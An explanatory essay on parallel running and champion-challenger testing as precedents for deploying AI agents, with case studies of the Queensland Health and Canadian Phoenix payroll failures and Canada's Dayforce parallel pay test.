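# Parallel Running and Champion-Challenger Testing as Precedents for Putting AI Agents into Service

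## What it means to run two systems side by side

Parallel running is a way to replace a system that an organisation depends on. For a limited period, the old and new systems process the same work and staff compare the results, but only one system's results take effect. Lenders and payment firms use a related practice, champion-challenger testing, to compare a new decision rule or statistical model with the one in use before they rely on it.

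Both practices help an organisation that has a working system and a new one that has passed its tests, but no proof that the new one will do the real work correctly. Tests cover the situations that somebody thought of, but a system that has run for fifteen years also handles situations that nobody remembers, such as an employee who changes grade mid-month while on half pay, or an exception that a programmer added for one depot and never wrote down. Engineers at the online fashion retailer Zalando faced this problem when they moved the handling of returned goods from an old program to a new one. Zalando's *Parallel Run Pattern* (2021) explains that they could read the old code but might misunderstand it, and that the existing tests did not cover all of it. So they sent real customer requests through both programs and compared the replies.

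### Four ways to change over

Running the old and new systems side by side is one of four common ways to switch from one to the other. *Implementation and Maintenance*, an open textbook chapter from eCampusOntario, describes the costs and risks of each.

In a direct changeover, the organisation picks a date, then switches the old system off and the new one on. This is the fastest and cheapest method, and it avoids the work of connecting the two systems. But it exposes everyone at once to any faults the tests missed. Some organisations have no other choice because the two systems cannot share a database or a licence.

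A phased changeover replaces one function at a time. An employer might introduce the new time-recording module in spring and the new pay calculation in autumn. If something breaks in spring, the fault probably lies in time recording or its connections to the old system. However, the project must build temporary links between the old and new systems, and *Information System Conversion in SMEs* notes that modules passing data between the two can create difficulties of their own.

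In a pilot, one group, such as a single branch, moves to the new system first. Any harm stays within that group, and the support team can concentrate on it. How much the organisation learns depends on the group it chooses. For example, a head office full of salaried staff is a poor test for a hospital with night shifts.

In a parallel changeover, the old and new systems both process all the work. eCampusOntario ranks this as the least risky method and by far the most expensive, since staff do the work twice and both systems need full support. An organisation that runs both systems but has nobody free to compare their results bears most of the cost and gets little of the protection. Operations that have an effect each time they run can also cause harm. For example, if the new system issues real refunds during the comparison, customers will be refunded twice, so the project has to disconnect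 such effects before the run starts.

A firm can combine these methods by running both systems in only one branch or for one module at a time. *Information System Conversion in SMEs* identifies eight variants in all.

### One payslip, two systems

Suppose an employer runs its March payroll through both systems. The old system pays people, while the new one only calculates what it would pay. The results for one warehouse worker are below. The figures are invented, and tax is simplified to 20% of everything above £1,000 after pension, with the travel allowance untaxed.

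| Line | Old system (£) | New system (£) | Difference (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pay, 150 hours | 2,400.00 | 2,400.00 | 0.00 |
| Shift allowance | 150.00 | 150.00 | 0.00 |
| Overtime, 10 hours | 240.00 | 255.00 | +15.00 |
| Travel allowance | 41.66 | 41.67 | +0.01 |
| Pension contribution, 5% | −139.50 | −140.25 | −0.75 |
| Income tax | −330.10 | −332.95 | −2.85 |
| Net pay | 2,362.06 | 2,373.47 | +11.41 |

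The employer compares the new system's results with those of the old one, which is the *reference system* here. *Reconciliation* means matching the two sets of results item by item and finding the cause of each difference. Five lines in the table differ, for two reasons. The first is the travel allowance of £500 a year. A twelfth of that is not a whole number of pence, and the old system drops the fraction while the new one rounds it. The other differences come from overtime. The old system pays time and a half on the basic rate of £16, but the new one pays it on £17, which includes the £1 shift allowance. The extra £15 raises the pension contribution and the tax.

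The pay agreement, not either payslip, determines which overtime figure is right. If the agreement counts the shift allowance towards overtime, the old system has underpaid shift workers, perhaps for years. A project team that treats every difference as a fault in the new system would then change that system to underpay them too. A reference system may itself be wrong, and Zalando's engineers list finding old faults among the advantages of a parallel run.

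A *tolerance* is the size of difference below which two results count as the same. A tolerance of one penny a line would accept the difference in the travel allowance and flag the one in overtime. A tolerance of £20 on net pay would accept both, and the employer would repeat the overtime error every month for every shift worker. The level of comparison matters as much as the size of the tolerance, because two errors in opposite directions can leave net pay unchanged. Mastering SAP's *Learn new methods for comparing payroll results*, a guide for users of the SAP business software, describes comparing results for each employee and each element of pay, which can reveal such errors.

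Practitioners differ on how closely the two systems' results must match. Das, in *Demystifying SAP payroll parallel testing*, accepts differences as long as the team can explain them. Wipro's consultancy page *Making payroll migration painless flawless and timely* adds that they should also fall within a range fixed beforehand, which guards against the team widening the range as the deadline nears. Oracle's *Parallel Test Checklist* is stricter and has payroll staff correct the data and rerun the calculation until every report is free of errors and agrees with the current system. But an explanation such as "the new system uses a different overtime base" doesn't establish whether the worker gets the right money, and requiring full agreement with the current system carries over its mistakes.

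Das describes the easier form of parallel run, in which testers rerun a past pay period for which the old system's results already exist. The team has no payday to meet and can repeat the run as often as it likes. Unlike a parallel run on current work, a rerun leaves out the clerks who enter late timesheets on the last afternoon. Both forms can also end before payments are sent to the bank, so Oracle advises employers to create the payment file and test that the receiving agency gets it.

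*Cutover* is the moment when the new system's results take effect and the old system's stop doing so. If a payroll cutover falls at the start of April, employees receive the April wages that the new system calculated. Mastering SAP's *How to plan and manage a successful payroll parallel run* describes the parallel run as usually a key input to the decision whether to go ahead. *Fallback* is a prepared way to return to the old system afterwards. For Zalando, this took one change to the software that routes requests. Fallback is harder for an employer, because the old payroll remains usable only while somebody keeps entering new starters and pay rises into it, and returning to it does not bring back wages that the bank has already paid out.

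### Champion and challenger

The correct amount on a payslip could be worked out on the day from the pay agreement. A lender learns whether it should have approved a loan only when the borrower repays or stops paying, so lenders use models to estimate which will happen. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. This definition excludes software that only applies fixed rules, and therefore most payroll calculation. *Model risk* is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Even an accurate model can do damage when it is used for a task it wasn't designed for.

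The *champion* is the model or decision rule now in use, and a *challenger* is a candidate the firm tests against it. *Adaptive Control*, by the American credit-scoring company FICO, adds that each challenger should differ from the champion in some defined and measurable way, for example by using another risk model or treating existing customers more generously.

A firm can test a challenger in two ways, which produce different kinds of evidence. A *shadow challenger* scores every case but decides none of them. In a *live split*, the challenger decides a randomly chosen share of real cases and the champion decides the rest.

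Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications. The champion approves 600 of them, and the shadow challenger would also approve 600. Both approve 550 and both refuse 350. The other 100, which they decide differently, are the *swap set*. Only the champion approves 50 of these, and only the challenger would approve the other 50. The lender can know the swap set's size and contents the same afternoon and look for patterns in it. For example, the challenger might turn down nearly everyone who is self-employed.

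The lender cannot know that afternoon which model is better. It has to wait for the *outcome window*, the time that must pass before anyone knows whether a decision was right, such as 12 months to see whether a loan defaults. After a year it learns how many of the champion's 50 repaid, but it never learns whether the challenger's 50 would have repaid, because the champion refused them and they never had a loan. Each of them is a *missing outcome*, a result that never becomes known because of the decision taken. Lenders can estimate what refused applicants would have done, a procedure listed as "reject inferencing" in the *Glossary* for bank examiners from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits. The estimate depends on assumptions about the people on whom the lender has the least evidence.

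A live split supplies part of the missing evidence. If the challenger decides one application in ten, some people whom the champion would have refused receive loans, and a year later the lender sees whether they repaid. The applications sent to the challenger must be chosen at random, so that the two groups of applicants differ only by chance. In a pilot, by contrast, the organisation picks a branch for convenience, and that branch may have unusual customers. Even a live split gives no repayment data on applicants whom both models refuse.

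A shadow challenger is enough where the outcome arrives regardless of the decision. Suppose a bank tests a model that forecasts how much cash a branch will need next Friday. Once Friday has passed, the bank can score both the old forecast and the new one, provided the branch did not run out of cash. FICO therefore goes too far in holding that only real transactions in a live environment can show whether a challenger's results are better or worse. Where the decision changes or hides the outcome, as in lending, a shadow challenger shows only where the two models disagree. The lender needs a live split to see what follows from the challenger's decisions, and in a live split real customers bear the challenger's mistakes.

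Software teams make the same distinction under other names. Confluent, a data-software company, distinguishes routing some traffic to a new system from calling both systems while still using the old one's answer. *Statement 30* of the Australian government's AI standard pairs "back-to-back" tests of two versions on historical data with A/B tests in a real-world setting.

### AI agents beside staff

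An *AI agent* is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) describe how an agent interprets a goal, breaks it into parts, looks up what it needs, calls on other software, monitors intermediate outcomes, and returns or executes a result within set limits. An agent that handles supplier invoices might read the invoice, find the purchase order, check the delivery record, and book the payment or write up the discrepancy. Unlike older office automation, which repeats fixed steps, or a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can choose its steps, and some of those steps change records or move money.

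Firms now run agents beside staff before launch, an arrangement often known as shadow mode. The agent and the staff work on the same real cases, but only the staff's results take effect. One reason for doing this is that agents are hard to check in any other way. Koch and Wellbrock cite research by Apostolou and colleagues on companies that could demonstrate advanced agents but did not put them into production because they had no mechanism for verifying the output. Koch and Wellbrock collected no field data themselves, so their paper is better evidence that the concern exists than of how widespread it is. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a cross-government testing framework, attributes the difficulty to agents being probabilistic and highly adaptive. An agent may treat the same invoice differently on Monday and Tuesday, so one correct result is weaker evidence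 than it would be for a payroll program.

When an AI agent runs alongside people doing the same job, the people are the reference system. This makes comparison difficult, because two experienced clerks may handle an odd invoice differently and both be right. The comparison also loses much of its value if the clerk sees the agent's answer first. Koch and Wellbrock recommend, among other patterns, a "prepare-and-approve" agent that drafts a booking for a person to confirm. This is a useful safeguard but not a parallel run, because a clerk who confirms a plausible draft has not worked out the answer independently.

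Shadow mode has a gap similar to the lender's missing outcomes. Suppose the agent's third step is to email the supplier about a missing order number. In shadow mode nobody sends the email, so the supplier never replies and the agent's fourth and fifth steps go untested. The more an agent's task depends on other people's responses, the less of it a shadow run can test.

### Length, differences and cutover

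Any organisation that compares two systems in this way has to decide three things.

- **How long to run both.** Zalando's engineers observe that live data will exercise potentially every real use "given enough time", which leaves open how much is enough. Two quiet months of payroll contain no year-end. A credit model needs at least its outcome window. For an agent the answer depends on how often the rare and costly cases turn up, and every extra week means paying for the work twice.
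- **What to do with the differences.** Somebody has to set the tolerance, find the causes, and rule on which side is right. That person needs an authority outside both systems, such as a pay agreement, and the authority to overrule the old way of working.
- **When to switch.** Confluent describes a switch once accuracy crosses a set threshold. Zalando set a separate threshold for each function, as the share of requests on which old and new had to agree, and moved the functions one by one. With an agent the decision can be finer still. *READY or Not*, a paper of September 2026 on whether an agent is fit for a particular business task, treats the question as a choice of oversight policy, a rule for when the agent may act alone and when a person may step in. The method in *READY or Not* (2026) picks the cheapest policy that meets set limits on reliability and risk, freezes it, and then checks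 it on cases that played no part in the choice.

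## Payroll switched over without a full comparison: Queensland Health in 2010 and Canada in 2016

In March 2010, the health service of Queensland, Australia, moved about 78,000 employees to a new payroll system. In 2016, the Canadian federal government did the same for about 290,000. Outside firms had advised both employers to run the old and new systems together first. Neither did so in full, and both then paid large numbers of staff the wrong amount. Auditors and a public inquiry later reconstructed the decisions, so readers can test the reasons for skipping a full comparison. It is less clear how much a comparison would have found, since some of the faults lay in rosters, data entry and staffing.

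### Queensland's partial comparison

Queensland Health paid its staff about A$210 million gross every second Wednesday. Thirteen awards (legal instruments that set pay and conditions in Australia) and five industrial agreements determined what each person earned, creating about 200 allowances and some 24,000 combinations of employee group and pay rule. The old payroll system, LATTICE, dated from 1997 and could not calculate all of this, so payroll clerks corrected the results by hand. The Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010) reports that these corrections affected an average of about 20% of payees per cycle over the last eight pay cycles.

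LATTICE's supplier stopped supporting it in 2008. Queensland's government had already chosen SAP's standard payroll package for its departments, and a rostering program, WorkBrain, that would turn each person's shifts into hours and allowances and pass them to the payroll package. It hired IBM to install the system. CorpTech, the government's central IT unit, held the contract, while Queensland Health had to pay the staff. IBM planned to adapt the system the Department of Housing already used for about 1,200 employees, and agreed to a fixed price of A$6.19 million with a start in August 2008. By March 2010 the estimate had passed A$24 million.

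Queensland Health's project compared the old and new payroll systems three times before launch. In July 2009 it compared individual pays for a 10% sample of employees that covered all employee types. The other two comparisons used only the average of the fortnightly totals. One showed a gap of A$1.2 million after adjustments. The other, in February 2010, showed a gap of only A$30,000, but it left out casual staff and overtime. After the launch, casual staff reported serious problems with their rosters and pay.

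Neither comparison could show how many people had the wrong pay, because overpayments and underpayments cancel out in a total. The A$1.2 million gap, about 0.6% of a normal fortnight's pay or some A$15 an employee, could therefore look tolerable even if many people were paid wrongly. The drop to A$30,000 is not good evidence of improvement either, because casual shifts and overtime are among the hardest things for a payroll to get right. Only the July 2009 sample could find errors in individual pays. Developers made many changes to the system over the next eight months, but the project never repeated the test.

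SAP recommended a much larger test, a full parallel pay run before the launch. The project board, whose members came from Queensland Health, CorpTech and IBM, declined because of the size and complexity of the task and saw no way to do it on a standard pay run. According to the Queensland Audit Office, the board put no other form of assurance in its place. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013), the report of the public inquiry, quotes David Manfield, who assessed the project's handling of risk. He traced the refusal to an early project decision that nobody reopened as the defects and manual workarounds accumulated.

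### How the board approved the switch

Payroll users began testing the new system in November 2008. They expected to finish in 11 weeks but took more than 14 months, and found many defects in each of the four rounds. In July 2009 the board revised its definitions of a serious defect, which moved some defects down a grade. It also changed the condition for passing the fourth round, requiring no defects of the highest severity and a plan for managing the rest.

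In January 2010 the testing company, KJ Ross, told the board it could either delay the launch until somebody had run a full test of the system and its connections, or accept the risk that untested functions would fail. The company's tester, Brett Cowan, warned that his team had tried only about 60% of real payroll situations and that the other 40% probably contained defects too. On 22 January the board ended user testing anyway, and a change to IBM's contract deemed the system to have passed.

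The board then had to approve three "gates". On 1 February it approved the technical cutover, in which IBM moved data out of LATTICE. The board relied on dashboard reports that gave each condition a coloured light. One condition, the process for managing defects, had a green light, but a note beside it warned that the work might not fit into the time available.

On 19 February the project directorate, the managers who advised the board, answered Cowan's report. They accepted that the open defects left some risk but judged that delay carried an equal or greater one, because it meant relying on LATTICE for longer. On 1 March two contractors, Terry Burns and Shah, also recommended going ahead. They warned that errors in one pay run could feed into the next until the operation became unsustainable, and said the project team was too tired to restart.

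At 6am on Sunday 14 March the directorate checked its list of conditions. At 7am the board met by telephone and approved the launch without dissent. Its minutes record that all planned cutover work had finished ahead of schedule. One condition was amber, with a plan to deal with it.

So the board knew that the project had completed its tasks and that defects remained, but it had no estimate of how many people, or which kinds of staff, might go unpaid, and no plan for what to do if they did. A month later the health minister, Lucas (2010), told the state parliament that roster entry and payslip processing had not been ready, and that the people responsible had underestimated the task of moving the data.

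### The first pay runs and the cost

The new system first paid staff on 24 March 2010. Jane Stewart, a senior manager at CorpTech, considered that pay run a success, although its service desk logged 151 incidents. The first run included no back-dated changes, such as a shift swap reported late that alters the previous fortnight's pay. These changes began with the second run, on 4 April, and errors in the data passing between WorkBrain and SAP then grew faster than expected. Missing data halted the third run. CorpTech brought in two SAP specialists to finish it, and Stewart told the inquiry that without them staff would not have been paid.

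Chesterman found that, for a considerable time, very many staff were paid too little, too much or nothing. The system did not become stable until about November 2011. Engineers made 422 defect fixes in the two and a half years after the launch.

KPMG's *Review of the Queensland Health Payroll System* (2012) estimated a total cost of A$1,253.5 million from the financial year 2010 to the financial year 2017. Of that, A$1,008.0 million was for running the payroll, which Queensland Health would have had to do in any case, and A$245.5 million was for repairing the system and studying what should replace it. The launch cost more than A$245.5 million, though, because payroll now needed about 500 more staff than under LATTICE. Running costs rose from A$59.2 million in the year of the launch to A$157.5 million two years later. By May 2012 Queensland Health had also overpaid staff by A$112.3 million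 and recovered only A$16.5 million of it.

### Canada's cancelled pilot

In 2009, Canada's government began replacing a 40-year-old system that processed about C$22 billion of pay a year for 101 departments and agencies. It expected to save C$70 million a year, mainly by replacing about 1,200 posts for pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors, with about 550 new ones at a Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Public Services and Procurement Canada led the project and hired IBM to adapt a commercial package, which it named Phoenix.

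The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) traces much of the later trouble to a choice in 2012. IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million, against an approved budget of C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of back pay, and cut the gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two. They also decided not to test some functions.

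The project still planned a pilot, in which one department would move to Phoenix while the old system kept paying everyone else. The executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, and because rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. Those faults made a trial necessary, but the department did not assess what it would lose by cancelling.

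The auditors later reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that the department had listed as necessary for the launch. Thirty were missing when departments started using Phoenix. Of the other 81, 20% had failed the department's own tests and nobody had retested them, so about 46 of the 111 were missing or had failed. The missing or failed functions included some that pay advisors needed every week. The auditors did not project this share onto the remaining 873 functions. The department had never tested Phoenix as a whole system, and pay advisors had not completed their final tests.

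### Who decided to launch Phoenix

By December 2015 several departments were worried enough that the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees spending and employment across the government, hired the consultancy Gartner to assess whether departments were ready. Gartner submitted its report on 11 February 2016, 13 days before the launch. It found a critical risk that Phoenix would not pay people accurately and on time. It advised starting with a few departments whose pay was simple, and running the old system in parallel in case anything went wrong. The Secretariat had invited the Phoenix executives to take part in the work and comment on the early findings, but they did not join until late January. The Secretariat passed on the report before the launch, but the auditors found that the executives did not consider its findings or advice.

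The executives relied on a different review, by the company S.i. Systems, which concluded on 27 January that Phoenix was ready. The executives had helped write its interview questions and had approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The review also raised significant concerns about security and the lack of tested contingency plans.

On 29 January the department briefed more than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run departments. Fourteen departments and agencies had just reported serious concerns about training, testing and the Pay Centre. The department's representatives said that Phoenix had over 100 outstanding defects and that manual workarounds were in place. Those attending could not formally challenge the plan. On 18 February the executives told their own deputy minister that everything was ready, without mentioning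 Gartner's findings or the defects they knew about. The first 34 departments and agencies switched to Phoenix on 24 February, and the other 67 on 21 April.

Nobody recorded the decision to launch, but the Auditor General of Canada concluded that the three executives had in effect made it themselves. Errors affected 30% of employees paid on 6 April 2016 and 51% of those paid on 19 April 2017. By June 2017, the overpayments and underpayments still to be corrected totalled more than C$520 million.

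### The case for going ahead

Margaret Berenyi, who headed CorpTech and sat on the Queensland board, gave the inquiry several reasons for not delaying the launch. Only a few dates in 2010 were suitable. Each month of delay would cost the state about A$1 million, and the people who understood the system might leave. LATTICE could not easily handle the new pay agreements that were coming. It might also fail, and then nobody would be paid.

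The last of these mattered most to the board, and it was a serious worry. Philip Hood's team at CorpTech maintained LATTICE without the supplier's help, and Hood told the inquiry that this became riskier with time. But he also said that the team would have carried on if the launch had been delayed. LATTICE had already run for about 18 months without its supplier, and most of the risks that Burns and Shah listed in March 2010 had appeared in an assessment from September 2007. Janette Jones, who ran payroll operations, thought LATTICE could possibly have lasted another six months, but she saw the real choice as launching or spending up to two more years on the project. Chesterman accepted that the risk might have been high but still found the decision wrong, because nobody had seriously looked at other ways to keep LATTICE going.

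At Berenyi's rate, even two more years of delay would have cost A$24 million, whereas KPMG put the cost of the projects to fix the payroll at A$220.5 million. The board couldn't have known that figure in advance, but it never estimated the cost of a bad launch to compare with the known monthly cost of delay.

Canada's representatives gave similar reasons at the briefing of 29 January. They said they had no money or pay advisors to keep the old system going, would have to request more funds, and might wait a long time for another chance to launch. These constraints were real by then, but the project team had helped create them in 2012 by cutting the work to fit the budget without asking for more money.

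A stronger objection is the double work that a parallel run usually requires. Queensland's clerks worked from paper forms that differed from district to district, and after each pay run they had only Monday and Tuesday mornings to make corrections. Canada's Pay Centre was already behind. In July 2015, its pay advisors could each handle about 150 employee files instead of the 200 the plan assumed. Both employers would have had to hire or borrow staff to run two systems properly.

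The board could also have argued that LATTICE was a poor reference system, though there is no sign that it did. Clerks corrected about 15,000 pays after each run, so comparing the new results with LATTICE's raw output would have shown thousands of differences caused by LATTICE's own errors. The project would have needed to compare the new results with the corrected pays and then check the remaining differences against the awards, which would have been slow for 78,000 people.

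Comparing pays is much faster for a sample. The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the project should have compared individual pays again for a sample of employees, given how many defects had appeared and how much the system had changed. It did not insist on the full run that SAP had recommended. If 1% of all pays were wrong, a random sample of 500 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. The sample would probably miss an error that affected only a dozen people on an unusual combination of rules, so the project would also have needed to pick some cases from each award and type of employee. Comparing pay line by line is laborious, but Canada has since done it in testing Dayforce, the system intended to replace Phoenix.

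### What a parallel run would have caught

Miscalculated pay caused only some of the two employers' problems. The table sorts the main problems by whether a parallel run would probably have revealed them, and distinguishes between rerunning a past pay period and running live on current work.

| Problem after launch | Rerun of a past period | Live parallel run |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland: some employees in the wrong pay group | Yes, if it compares individuals | Yes |
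| Queensland: temporary staff unpaid because their end dates had not been updated | Yes, if it uses the transferred records | Yes |
| Queensland: errors once back-dated changes began | Only if it covers several periods in a row | Yes, from the second period |
| Queensland: WorkBrain slow or frozen with many users | No | Yes, if all clerks use it as they normally would |
| Queensland: about 20,000 unprocessed forms at launch | No | In part, but double entry would add to the backlog |
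| Canada: no function for processing back pay | Yes | Yes |
| Canada: too few trained pay advisors | No | In part, but double entry would add to the shortage |

Errors in pay groups and transferred records are the easiest to find because they show up as a wrong amount for a particular person. The July 2009 sample could have revealed these errors only if they already existed.

Other faults depended on volume. When Queensland's clerks created two one-off payments in the same second, the system gave both files the same time code and processed only one. This would almost never happen with a few test users, but it did with a full payroll office at work, and staff went without the payment. IBM's tests had assumed lighter daily loads than the clerks produced, so a full-scale live run was the most likely way to find the fault.

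The length of a parallel run also matters, because a run of one fortnight would have missed the back-dated changes that disrupted the second pay run in April 2010. Reproducing the sequence that Burns and Shah had feared would have taken at least two or three consecutive pay periods, with late forms included.

The sources differ on how much to blame the software. The Queensland Audit Office sampled errors after the launch and generally traced them to unprocessed adjustments, wrongly entered rosters, manual mistakes and difficulty in interpreting the awards. IBM also denied that faulty code explained the trouble. Chesterman accepted that working practices had contributed, but he found the system itself defective and thought a well-built one might have made the other problems manageable. His view is more convincing because the software also slowed the clerks down. WorkBrain sometimes reported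 that it had failed to publish a roster when it had succeeded, so clerks submitted the roster again and added to the load. A parallel run would have exposed such faults through wrong payslips, whatever the cause, but staff would have had to trace the errors beyond the two pay calculations to the roster and the paper form.

For Canada, the value of a parallel run is less certain. The executives already knew that Phoenix could not process back pay and that many tests had failed or never finished, so more evidence of the same kind might have changed nothing. A parallel run would, however, have shown how many employees would be paid incorrectly and by how much. With a report showing thousands of wrong payslips, it would have been harder to tell the deputy minister that everything was ready. But he would have had to see that report, and all his information about Phoenix came from the executives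 who wanted to launch it.

### Losing the old system and its staff

Neither employer had a workable fallback. Queensland Health had no plans for handling missing or incorrect pay, and it reorganised payroll work at the same time as it replaced the software. It moved clerks who had worked with particular hospitals into regional hubs, where they did not know the local staff or rosters, and split rostering and payroll duties between different employees. Going back to LATTICE would have meant updating its records and undoing these changes while the payroll office was struggling to produce the next pay.

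Canada had a contingency plan, but finished it less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. The plan dealt mostly with Phoenix failing to operate at all. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff solved the problem, so the plan offered little help when Phoenix ran every fortnight but paid people incorrectly.

By then many of the people who ran the old system had left. Between 2012 and early 2016 the department moved pay work from 46 departments and agencies to Miramichi, and many experienced pay advisors did not move with it. The government could still run the old software, but it didn't have enough people to run it for everybody. A parallel run beginning in February 2016 would have needed the staff whose departure was meant to pay for Phoenix. To run both systems, the government would have had to delay the job cuts until it had confirmed that Phoenix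 worked, and give up some of the promised savings.

Until late April, Canada still had a partial fallback, because the old system was paying the staff of 67 departments and agencies while the first 34 used Phoenix. If the executives had kept the original seven-month interval between the two waves, they could have reviewed several months of Phoenix pay and still stopped the second wave. On 6 April, three in ten employees had errors in their pay, and the second wave went ahead on schedule 15 days later.

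## Comparing pay line by line: Canada's tests of Dayforce against Phoenix

Canada's government plans to replace Phoenix with Dayforce, a commercial package that combines pay with personnel records. Unlike in 2016, it began comparing the new payroll with the old one years before the launch, and it has published detailed figures from one of the tests.

Shared Services Canada's *Next Generation Human Resources and Pay Final Findings Report* (2024) describes that test. The agency, which provides IT to other departments, led a trial of Dayforce under a contract signed in September 2021. Five departments took part, and Phoenix continued to pay everyone. The supplier, Ceridian, has since renamed itself Dayforce.

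### How a payroll parallel test works

A payroll team usually tests on a period it has already paid. It first copies the records the old system used: each person's grade, rate of pay and deductions, and the hours and allowances claimed for the period. The copy should match those records as they stood on the day of the old run. If a clerk corrects someone's grade in April and the team copies the records in June to test the March payroll, the new system will use the corrected grade. Its result will then differ from the old one even though both systems work correctly.

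The two systems rarely use the same pay codes, so the team makes a table matching each old code to its new counterpart. If the old system pays weekend overtime under one code and the new one uses two, the team has to add the two new amounts before comparing the total with the old amount.

The new system then calculates the period without paying anyone. A matching program pairs the results by employee, period and pay code. Where a line appears in only one system, its full amount counts as a difference. The team sorts the results into four classes:

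- **Within tolerance:** the two amounts are the same or nearly so.
- **Expected:** the team knew before the run that these lines would differ, for example because it had left some timesheets out of the copy.
- **Explained:** the team traced the cause after the run.
- **Unexplained:** nobody has found the cause yet.

The team should write down the expected differences before it sees any results, because afterwards it is tempting to call an awkward difference expected.

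Tracing differences by cause is faster than tracing them by employee. On the warehouse worker's payslip, a single overtime rule changed four lines, and the same rule would change several lines for every colleague who worked overtime on a shift. So the team looks for patterns, such as one pay code that is always 6% too high, and first corrects the cause that affects the most lines. It then reruns the same pay period to check whether the correction worked and whether it changed any lines that had matched before.

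Most practitioners don't expect identical results, because the old system makes mistakes and two correct methods can give slightly different amounts. Testers in the Canadian trial noticed that Dayforce and the government used different bases for some calculations, such as hourly and annual rates. For example, a salary of C$70,000 divided by 26 fortnights comes to C$2,692.31, but a system that converts the salary to an hourly rate, rounds that to C$35.90 and multiplies it by 75 hours pays C$2,692.50. Matching the old system to the cent would require custom code, which the government wants to avoid because Phoenix already has hundreds of customisations to maintain.

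### Which pay periods to test

Payroll projects commonly rerun two or three periods, though there is no fixed rule. Which periods they choose matters at least as much as how many. The first should be as uneventful as possible, such as a spring fortnight with no pay rises. The team needs to start by finding errors that affect nearly everyone, such as a wrong tax setting or a badly converted salary table, because these would hide subtler faults.

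Later tests should include pay periods that are hard to process. In Canada, the obvious choice is a period with retroactive pay, which employees receive when a collective agreement sets rates from a date before its signing. The system must compare what employees were paid in each earlier period with what they were owed, and pay the difference. The team therefore has to load the data for those earlier periods too.

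Comparing pay from late in the year checks whether the new system keeps running totals correctly. Canadian employees stop contributing to the national pension plan and to employment insurance once their contributions reach a yearly maximum, so a well-paid employee's deductions fall partway through the year. A test on two fortnights in February would not show whether the new system stops these contributions at the right point. The team can test this without waiting for autumn by rerunning pay periods from the previous autumn, but it has to load the totals up to that date correctly.

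### The test of 58,098 pay lines

Shared Services Canada ran its parallel test on 2,371 employees of Canadian Heritage, the department for culture and sport. It compared 58,098 pay lines, about 24.5 per person, covering earnings, deductions, taxes and garnishments (money withheld to pay an employee's debts). The tolerance was one dollar either way.

| Class | Share of lines | Lines (approx.) | What the class contained |
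|---|---|---|---|
| Within tolerance | 52% | 30,200 | Exact matches and differences of up to C$1 |
| Expected | 6% | 3,500 | Timesheets and other pay actions left out of the copied data, and back-dated changes that needed older records |
| Explained | 42% | 24,400 | Differences traced afterwards, mainly to data and configuration |
| Unexplained | 0% | 0 | None |

The testers therefore had to account for about 27,900 lines, or roughly 12 for each employee. At five minutes a line, checking each one separately would have taken more than 2,300 hours, well over a year's work for one person. If the number of lines per employee stayed the same, a single fortnight's pay for the 250,000 employees the Pay Centre serves would produce nearly three million lines to explain. A test on that scale is practical only if most differences share a few causes and the team corrects those causes between runs.

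A match rate of 52% overstates the number of separate faults, because one wrong input can alter gross pay, pension contributions and several taxes. It also doesn't show how many people would have received the wrong net pay. Shared Services Canada did not publish the share of employees whose lines all matched, which would have been more useful for deciding whether to launch.

A one-dollar tolerance is sensible for rounding, but it also counts lines as matching when they contain a small error that always runs in the same direction. An employee who received 90 cents too little every fortnight would lose C$23.40 a year. Across 250,000 employees, that would come to nearly C$6 million. A team can catch such an error by adding up the differences within tolerance for each pay code. Rounding differences mostly cancel out, so a large total points to a fault.

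The expected differences were the smallest class, but they included back pay, which had caused some of the worst trouble in the past. The testers had predicted that Dayforce could not process back-dated changes correctly because the test environment lacked the full pay history. This explained the mismatch but did not show that Dayforce would calculate back pay correctly.

The explained differences had several causes. Shared Services Canada attributes 39% of the issues it investigated to data anomalies, meaning data that was missing or was converted or interpreted incorrectly. It says another 28% disappeared once Ceridian changed Dayforce's configuration. It does not break down the remaining third. These percentages are shares of issues, not pay lines, so they do not show how much of the 42% each cause produced. Dayforce also could not yet meet two requirements, which Ceridian added to its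 development plans.

In its view, the data anomalies did not reflect on Dayforce's ability to calculate pay. That is a fair judgement of the calculation, but employees would still have been paid the wrong amount. Ceridian had prepared the data by hand, a method that Shared Services Canada thought might not work for the whole government. A launch would depend on a new conversion process that the test had not covered.

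Nobody repeated the parallel comparison after the configuration changes, which left a larger gap, although Ceridian carried the changes into later tests of other kinds. The published 52% match rate therefore describes Dayforce before the corrections, and no figure exists for afterwards. The rate would probably have risen, but only a rerun could show by how much, or whether fixing one group's pay had introduced errors in another's. Queensland Health had made the same omission before its launch, but Canada was at a much earlier stage, and Shared Services Canada said that a viable system was not necessarily a ready one.

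The choice of department also limits what the result can show. Canadian Heritage's role was to test situations common across the public service. Shared Services Canada used separate test cases for ships' crews, lightkeepers and nurses, whose pay is much more complicated. It did not test border guards or prison officers and extrapolated from the other groups. Pay for these groups might match far less often in a parallel test.

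### When the old system is wrong

The test used Phoenix as the reference system, which has a long record of wrong payments. Shared Services Canada recognised the problem and said the aim was not to replicate Phoenix's payments. But it did not publish how many pay lines Phoenix got wrong and Dayforce got right. With 2,371 employees in the test, there were very likely some.

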